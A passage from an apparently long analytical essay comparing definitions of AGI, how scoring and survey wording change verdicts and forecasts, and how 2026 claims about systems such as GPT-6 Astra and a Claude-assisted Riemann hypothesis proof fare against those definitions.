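| Average | 57% | 58% | 90% |
| Abilities with at least half marks | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 0% |
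| Minimum | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The middle column shows a weakness of the geometric mean. Raising the memory storage mark from 0 to 1 increases the mean from 0% to 49%, though the system has hardly changed. An examiner unsure which of the two marks to give could therefore change the final score by almost half the scale.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that averages should be stricter because abilities depend on one another. A person with very poor working memory, for example, will struggle to reason. He uses an average with an adjustable setting, *p*, which gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1 and the geometric mean at *p* = 0. As *p* falls further, the weakest scores count for more and the result approaches the lowest score. His final score is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

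By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.) A system with nine perfect abilities and one zero would score about 38%, compared with an ordinary average of 90%.

Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, even though one of its scores, on memory, is zero. A single zero would make the whole mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of full marks. The result depends heavily on this number, and nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose the right one. With the published scores, a floor of a thousandth gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 31%, a millionth gives 15%, and a billionth gives 8%.

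Fourati supports his 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support because several systems had scored above 80% on those puzzles by April 2026, according to a table compiled by the company IntuitionLabs, but Fourati's score cannot rise above about 38% as long as any of the ten abilities remains at zero.

A simpler way to be strict is to keep the ordinary average and raise the pass mark. To average 95% across ten equally weighted abilities, a system must score at least 50% on each, because perfect scores on the other nine would bring the average to only 90%. A system could therefore pass with 50% on memory if its other scores were perfect, but it could not pass with zero. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses this 95% threshold. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimates a 50% chance that some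 system will reach it by the end of 2028.

### Whether AI has a general factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a different sense. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. In this sense, intelligence is general because abilities are correlated, however many there are.

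Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, as the mental tests. Across the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

He then divided the models by release date and used four of the benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. The drop came when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Those models outperformed others on difficult mathematics, while the others did relatively better at recalling facts.

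The rise and fall in the title is based on only eight models for the 92% figure and four for the 64%. With four models, the largest factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random numbers, and will usually account for much more. Krakauer says the small samples make his conclusions provisional. He also says the factor might be so strong without any shared ability behind it, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, models learn from much the same text, and companies work to improve their results on the same well-known benchmarks. A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which he cites, found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models.

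A strong factor also doesn't make a system broad. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in memory. One factor explains all the differences between them, yet all three are far worse at memory than at mathematics.

The factor is more informative about change over time. The earlier ten-task example assumed that every ability improves at the same rate, which would produce a strong common factor. If the decline Krakauer reports is real, progress has become less even, and systems that already meet a "most tasks" definition could take longer to meet an "all tasks" one.

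### Searching for failures

In Chollet's ARC-AGI, every puzzle has a new rule. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. People find the puzzles easy, and knowing many facts does not help.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, stayed hard for AI for only a short time. The best entry in the official 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles. The table from IntuitionLabs gives a top score of 97.9% by April 2026, for a system from Confluence Lab, but that score comes from a public leaderboard, not the competition. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July 2026, says the charts for the first two versions now look the same, while the third, ARC-AGI-3, still separates AI from people.

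ARC-AGI is better at showing that a system lacks generality than at showing that a system is general. A system that fails puzzles people solve easily is missing something people have, but a system that solves them has shown only that it can solve one kind of puzzle.

Legg told Patel that he would first want a system to reach human performance on a very comprehensive suite of tests. He would then invite people to look for any kind of cognitive task that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they tried hard and failed, he would conclude that the system was probably AGI.

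People could apply this "all tasks" rule because it calls for a search for failures instead of a complete list of tasks, which nobody can write. Legg accepts that some undiscovered failure might remain, but thinks it would make no practical difference. The word "typically" also excludes rare skills, so a system would not fail for being unable to write a symphony, since most people can't either.

The result depends on who searches and for how long. If testers chose 300 tasks at random and the system matched people on all of them, they could be about 95% confident that it falls short on fewer than 1% of such tasks. Legg's searchers would instead target suspected weaknesses, which makes the test harder to pass but means that nobody can use the result to estimate the percentage of tasks the system fails. A company could also invite a few friendly testers for an afternoon and present the search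 as thorough.

### Checking a claim against several definitions

Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes testing a definition of AGI before testing the system. The procedure scores each definition on five criteria for whether it could settle a public dispute, then identifies who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies and checks the result, and who may change the rules.

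Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on graded levels of capability, psychological tests or the efficiency of learning. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it takes the well-educated adult from *A Definition of AGI* but requires only "many" tasks, whereas that definition requires all ten abilities.

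The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts may be out of date. Aguilera Briones also worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, and says other people need to repeat the exercise.

### Measuring above human level

*A Definition of AGI* already gives GPT-5 10 out of 10 for mathematics. A system that could prove the Navier–Stokes result described earlier would also get 10. Capping the score at 10 is useful for measuring AGI, because it stops brilliant mathematics from making up for a lack of memory. But a system that only just matched a well-educated adult in every ability would get 100%, the same score as a superintelligence.

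Percentiles have the same problem. A system outperforms 100% of a sample whether it beats the best person in it narrowly or by an enormous margin. *From AGI to ASI* sets an even higher standard for ASI, the performance of large groups of experts, and no existing test battery has been given to such a group.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to extend measurement past human level by comparing a system with teams of experts on several families of tasks. For each family it calculates a margin:

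m = (q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>H</sub>) / (s / √n)

Here q<sub>A</sub> is the system's average score, q<sub>H</sub> is the experts' average, n is the number of tasks, and s measures how much the gap between the system's and the experts' scores varies from task to task. The system counts as superhuman in that family if m reaches a threshold (the paper suggests 2). To count as a superintelligence, it must be superhuman in every family tested and also show self-improvement that keeps accelerating.

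This margin grows with the number of tasks, even if the system's lead over experts stays the same. Suppose experts average 80 out of 100, the system averages 81, and s is 10. With 25 tasks, m is 0.5 and the system does not qualify. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and it qualifies, although it is still only one point better. The margin shows how confident testers can be that the system is ahead of the experts, but the usual requirement for superintelligence, that it "far exceeds humans", concerns the size of the lead.

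Another approach is to use a scale with no fixed top. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. Scores can keep rising as long as people write harder benchmarks. However, the index does not express scores as a percentage of human level, so the difference of about 12 points does not show how much closer AI has come to superintelligence.

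In March 2025, Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI abilities are too uneven for a single threshold to mark AGI, and recommended watching for specific dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level virology. Seven months later, *A Definition of AGI* set a threshold, but it kept some of the earlier approach by separately defining six other kinds of AI. Three of these are dangerous or hard to control: AI that can create a pandemic, AI that can attack a country's infrastructure, and AI that can sustain and defend itself indefinitely.

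The remaining three are closer to what people expect to follow AGI. Recursive AI can do all AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 wording and give it no score. Replacement AI does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete.

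"A Definition of AGI" notes that some of these systems could arrive before AGI. For instance, a system that automated AI research but couldn't process sound would score at most 90%, so it would not be AGI, but it could still qualify as Recursive AI. Replacement AI must do physical work and cost less than a human worker. The ten abilities cover neither requirement, so a system could score 100% and still be too expensive to replace anyone.

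## What surveys and forecasts show when the wording changes

Unlike test batteries, which score existing systems, surveys collect forecasts of when a future system will meet a standard. That standard varies between surveys, and sometimes between groups within the same survey, so comparing the answers can show how much the definition of AGI affects the forecast. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, replacing "every task" with "every occupation" moved the expected date by about 70 to 100 years.

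### Every task or every occupation

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It randomly assigned each respondent one of two questions. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

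Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these dates:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
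| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Not everyone answered these questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for every task and 774 for every occupation.

Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is later. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) both define full automation as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task", so they treat an occupation as a kind of task. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, intended "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation, according to *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee.

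The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation, only ten years apart. Most of the gap comes from the later part of the curves, where the data are thin. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the last of those years for occupations was 50 years away, so any later date, after 2073, is extrapolated from their answers.

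Forecasts also change with the way a question asks about time. In 2023, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, while people who named the year for a fixed probability put it 17 years away, even though the definition was the same. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves also takes judgement. The answers about tasks and occupations can be combined into one forecast, which the former employee's post gives as 2073, a date that matches the answers to neither question.

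### Why jobs came later than tasks

Grace and her co-authors write that they do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. The former employee considers them one by one in the post.

Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. People answering about occupations might therefore have allowed for a war or a pandemic. But the disruption would have to delay AI by decades, and COVID did not. According to the post, most respondents probably didn't read the instructions that closely either.

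Some respondents may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. This is an easy mistake to make. A 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", the reading the survey ruled out. But this mistake could explain the whole gap only if respondents expected employers to keep hiring people for more than half a century after machines could do every job better and for less money.

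Another possibility is that "occupation" made people think of physical work and "task" did not. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention this in a preprint of the same paper, but their own data count against it. When they asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77). Surgery takes far more dexterity than AI research, yet in the 2016 survey North American respondents expected machines to match surgeons in about 41 years and AI researchers in about 124. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) also reports that North Americans expected machines to do every task in 74 years, about 50 years sooner than they expected machines to match AI researchers, so they apparently did not count AI research as a task.

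That fits the post's favored explanation, which is that people imagine a task as something small and well specified. Writing a function fits that description, but deciding which of a client's six vague requests matters most, or noticing months later that a decision was wrong, is part of a job. The examples in the survey may have encouraged this, because people saw either four specific tasks or four specific occupations before the general question, and they expected the occupations to take longer. The post suggests using the existing data to check whether people who happened to see harder tasks gave later dates for "every task".

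If this explanation is right, the two questions differ in breadth, because "every occupation" covers both the small tasks and whatever connects them, such as learning on the job. The survey results do not establish which question better matches AGI. The former employee thinks "every task" sounds closer to the usual definitions, but notes that most AI safety researchers would not call a system AGI if it could not do an AI researcher's job. By that standard, "every occupation" may be the better guide. Most people who cite the surveys give only the earlier date.

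Neither question strictly requires a general system, because a thousand specialised machines could together do every task without any of them being AGI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up survey that went back to some of the 2016 respondents, makes this explicit by asking when machines could "collectively" do almost all economically relevant tasks.

### Most tasks, 90% and 99%

An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, conducted in 2012 and 2013, asked when machines would match or beat a typical person at "most human professions" instead of "every" one (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to specify whether "most" referred to most professions or to the professions most working people have. If 60% of a country's workers were in 20 of its 400 professions, a machine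 that mastered those 20 would meet the second definition with just 5% of the professions.

AI Impacts based its 2016 definition on Müller and Bostrom's and deliberately made it stricter. The date moved from 2040 to 2061, but the respondents had changed as well as the wording. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference for people working on AGI, while the 29 who were among the most cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) repeated the "most human professions" question with a larger sample of experts. The medians were 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists, slightly later than the 2057 that Grace and her co-authors give for their own respondents on "every task". Much of the apparent effect of the stricter wording may therefore come from the change in respondents.

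A better comparison asks the same people about different shares of the same tasks, as Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) did in *Forecasting Transformative AI* with people attending three AI conferences in 2018. They counted every task that people are paid to do, including physical work. The table converts the median answers into calendar years.

| Share of paid tasks AI could do | Expected year |
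|---|---|
| 21.5% | 2018 |
| 40% | 2023 |
| 60% | 2028 |
| 90% | 2043 |
| 99% | 2068 |

The last two rows are dates for a 50% chance, while the others are estimates of the share itself, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Still, respondents expected going from 60% to 90% to take 15 years, and going from 90% to 99% to take another 25. They put AGI less than ten years away if it means a bare majority of tasks, and fifty years away if it means virtually all tasks. They expected progress to be much slower on the last few tasks, whereas the earlier ten-task example assumed steady progress down the list.

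Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, also gave different forecasts when the definition changed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a forecasting tournament on existential risks. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 50% chance that by 2060 there would be "advanced AI", which the tournament defined by a list of criteria. In a survey afterward, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, despite the later date. The survey used a more demanding definition, AI that is cheap and "fully substitutable for human labor" or has a comparably profound effect.

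### From human level to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines would be to greatly surpass "every human in most professions" once they could do most professions as well as a typical human. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Both levels of ability refer to "most professions", so the question isolates the rise from a typical person's performance to well beyond the best person's.

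Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answered a similar question, but one that started from machines that could already do every task better than human workers. The median respondent again gave a 10% chance of AI becoming vastly better than humans within two years. The median chance within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys.

The surveys do not show that a stricter definition of AGI shortens the wait for superintelligence, although it should. In the ten-task example, the wait was eight years from a bare majority of tasks and four from all ten. But survey respondents who started from "every task" were, if anything, less confident of reaching superintelligence within thirty years. One reason may be that AI Impacts also set a higher bar for superintelligence, asking about superiority in all professions and not just most. The choice of respondents also matters a great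 deal. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median probability of superintelligence within thirty years was 90% among the AGI conference group and 50% among the most cited researchers.

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecast for when AI could do "every task" moved 14 years earlier, but their answers about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence barely changed.

### The newest expert panel

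AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a fourth survey, from 2024, whose results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. The newest expert figures come from a different panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. It includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with a separate group of superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Requiring 90% within each occupation is stricter than requiring 90% of all tasks, because a system that was very bad at one small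 profession would not qualify, however well it did elsewhere.

The median expert expected this AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of this AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%). The overall chance probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s, although medians from different questions do not combine exactly.

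A footnote on the same page defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system at the 95th percentile in everything would meet the main definition but not this one.

The panel's date was slightly later than the 2047 that researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023, even though the panel's definition was easier to meet and AI had improved enormously in the meantime. The definition excluded physical work, and it allowed the system to fail a tenth of the tasks in each job and to cost more than a person. The later date may reflect the panel's different members or its different question, which was when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. A sceptical panel could take years to agree about a system that already met the definition.

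Questions about future votes are easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute's report presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities. Every expert could be certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and so put the chance of a majority for "rapid" at zero. After the criticism, the institute changed the wording of *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

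### Forecasts with a named threshold

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, gives much earlier dates. Its main AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve job-interview programming problems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, forecasters in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of this by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 the median forecast was around 2070.

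These criteria suit a forecasting site because someone can check them. But they cover only a small sample of what people do, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most jobs. According to the RAND review, the need for checkable criteria probably makes such forecasts earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The car-assembly criterion has the opposite effect and makes forecasts later, because a system that could do every cognitive task would satisfy most definitions of AGI but fail here if no robot could put the car together.

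The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much higher threshold, "top human-expert dominating AI", meaning an AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In the ten-task example, the system reached that level midway between AGI under the "all" rule and superintelligence. A date for this milestone and the Metaculus date therefore refer to systems with quite different abilities.

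Legg gives separate dates for two thresholds, so the gap between them can't come from differences between respondents. In December 2025, The Decoder reported that he saw a 50% chance by 2028 of minimal AGI, which can do what people typically can, and expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after that. That gap is far shorter than the 25 years that the 2018 conference attendees put between 90% and 99% of paid tasks, perhaps partly because his thresholds leave out physical work. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that he provisionally raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65% on 25 November 2026.

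Hassabis expects AGI sooner than Legg had forecast. In October 2026, he predicted it would arrive in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Kanchwala reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis had said three to five years. His definition, the full range of human cognitive abilities, is close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg had placed in the early 2030s, though he may have brought that date forward since. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing would be extraordinary, but the test measures the level a system can reach in physics and very little of its breadth.

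Kanchwala notes that at Davos in January 2025, Amodei similarly forecast that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years away. Amodei's "almost all" allows exceptions that Hassabis's "the full range" does not.

Different definitions do not fully explain why AGI forecasts disagree. The RAND review found that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. It also separates the date when a capability first exists from the date when it changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

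### Comparing the forecasts with events

Forecasts of AGI have no track record because people cannot agree on whether it has happened. There is also some reason to doubt them, because predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away whenever people are asked, as Müller and Bostrom noted. Their own respondents put human-level AI about 27 years away. The 2023 AI Impacts respondents put "every task" 24 years away, and the 2026 expert panel gave the same figure for AGI. The 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts answers, about 45 and 38 years, do not fit the pattern.

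Forecasts of particular tasks are easier to check, but they are not consistent with the forecasts for "every task." AI Impacts asked about 18 of the same tasks in 2016 and in the later surveys. The expected dates for 15 of them moved later, while the date for "every task" moved earlier. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, three years later than the forecast for "every task." Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent.

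The 2026 panel's short-term forecasts look cautious. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert chose 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

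Accurate short-term forecasts may not show who is right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level AI, so they could predict the same scores every year and still disagree about the date.

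## Which definitions the AI systems of 2026 meet

Between December 2025 and September 2026, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman, whose companies build AI systems or sell the chips they run on, each said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. They meant quite different things, and none of them named a test that a system had passed.

### What Altman, Huang and Brockman claimed

Altman was mostly giving up on the word. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and around the same time told Bloomberg News that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". In December he told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". Windows Central quotes him proposing that everyone accept this ("okay, fine, we built AGIs") and talk about superintelligence instead. He said "we never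 defined that", although OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018. He also said that AGI had not changed the world much. That would be odd if he had meant AGI in the charter's sense, because software that outperformed people at most paid work would probably have changed a great deal.

In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of a billion dollars within five to twenty years. Huang answered, "I think it's now," and pointed out that Fridman had not said "forever", so a company that was worth a billion dollars only briefly would count. Later in the conversation, he put the chance of 100,000 of the AI agents popular at the time building another Nvidia at "zero percent".

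Jensen Huang did not define AGI when he announced in September that it had arrived. He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He plainly does, which doesn't make him wrong, but other people can't check his claim without a definition.

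Brockman was more careful. At Astra's release he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But he also left it "up to the reader" to decide whether the model qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", but did not say where that threshold was. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's claim as a historical one about when an era began, rather than a claim that someone had measured AGI and Astra had passed. Bauschard's own verdict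 was "Proto-AGI".

### How researchers replied

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It points out that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, but Astra has no results for many of them. It relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by text, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot account for.

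The available scores are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra scored lower on tests closer to office and software work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It still fails some tasks on each test, but determining where it does worse than people would require human scores on the same tests.

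Marcus answered with the list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, and bet on whether AI would achieve that by the end of 2027. They would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or novel. Two require expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do, and include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

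The pass mark produces some strange results. A system that succeeded at all four everyday tasks and both expert ones would score six and fail, while a system that could not follow a film or a novel could pass by succeeding at everything else. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* fairly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, but the objection does not apply to the everyday tasks. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, though he had not had early access to Astra and wanted to see how it would do.

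Two of the researchers who launched the AGI movement were not convinced either. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, although it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Few people can do what Goertzel does, so a system limited to his abilities could still exceed a typical person. Joscha Bach's objection is that a truly intelligent system would learn more from much less reading, and it applies to Astra as much as to any earlier language model. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, dates AGI to the first models that mastered language, so in his view it arrived before Astra.

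### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest case of AI doing more than any person had done came two months after these arguments. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been unable to prove it since 1859. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several proof checkers.

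Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived, because he thinks an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. Alpöge did guide Claude, but he also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Working without guidance is also a strange requirement for general intelligence, since doctoral students depend on their supervisors for years and nobody concludes that they lack it.

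Marcus also complained that the proof was enormous and hardly elegant. That objection became much weaker within days, when a 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his computer checks had confirmed both versions.

His point about breadth is stronger. Claude could rely on Lean to catch its mistakes and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in Lean, while medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus likens the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to much outside chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree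 about how alarming this is, but both link the success to the ability to check answers. Neither claims the proof shows that AI can judge the quality of a novel or what a client really wants.

### Two scores on the same puzzles

In July 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was still easy for people but not for AI. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. By September, Astra had two scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

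The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model. With the standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It also preserves Astra's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions to fit the model's input limit.

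The headline scores also come from different settings for how hard the model thinks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the test, gives both sets of results:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

When Astra can keep its earlier reasoning, extra effort barely changes its score. Without that reasoning, it scores about 36 points lower even at maximum effort. Brockman had told Stratechery that letting a model write things down goes "unreasonably far" as a substitute for memory. In these games, Astra with only its written notes scored a little under two-thirds of what it scored when it kept its reasoning.

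Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies under identical conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness. But that harness kept Astra's own thoughts and gave it no information about the games. The people who took the test also kept their thoughts, so 99.9% is probably the fairer score for comparing Astra with humans.

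ARC Prize's human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who finished. Astra, at maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is harder to beat than the average tester. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If the games behind Astra's scores are similar, even its 62.7% is above the average person's score.

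Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation is a poor explanation for the 62.7% score, which comes from the same minimal harness used for every company.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and fixed goals, unlike most of life. According to Bauschard, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap, and the next version of the test will focus on it. The result does not answer Bach either, because Astra learned each game from very little experience of it only after the largest training run OpenAI had ever done.

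### Freelance projects and wrong guesses

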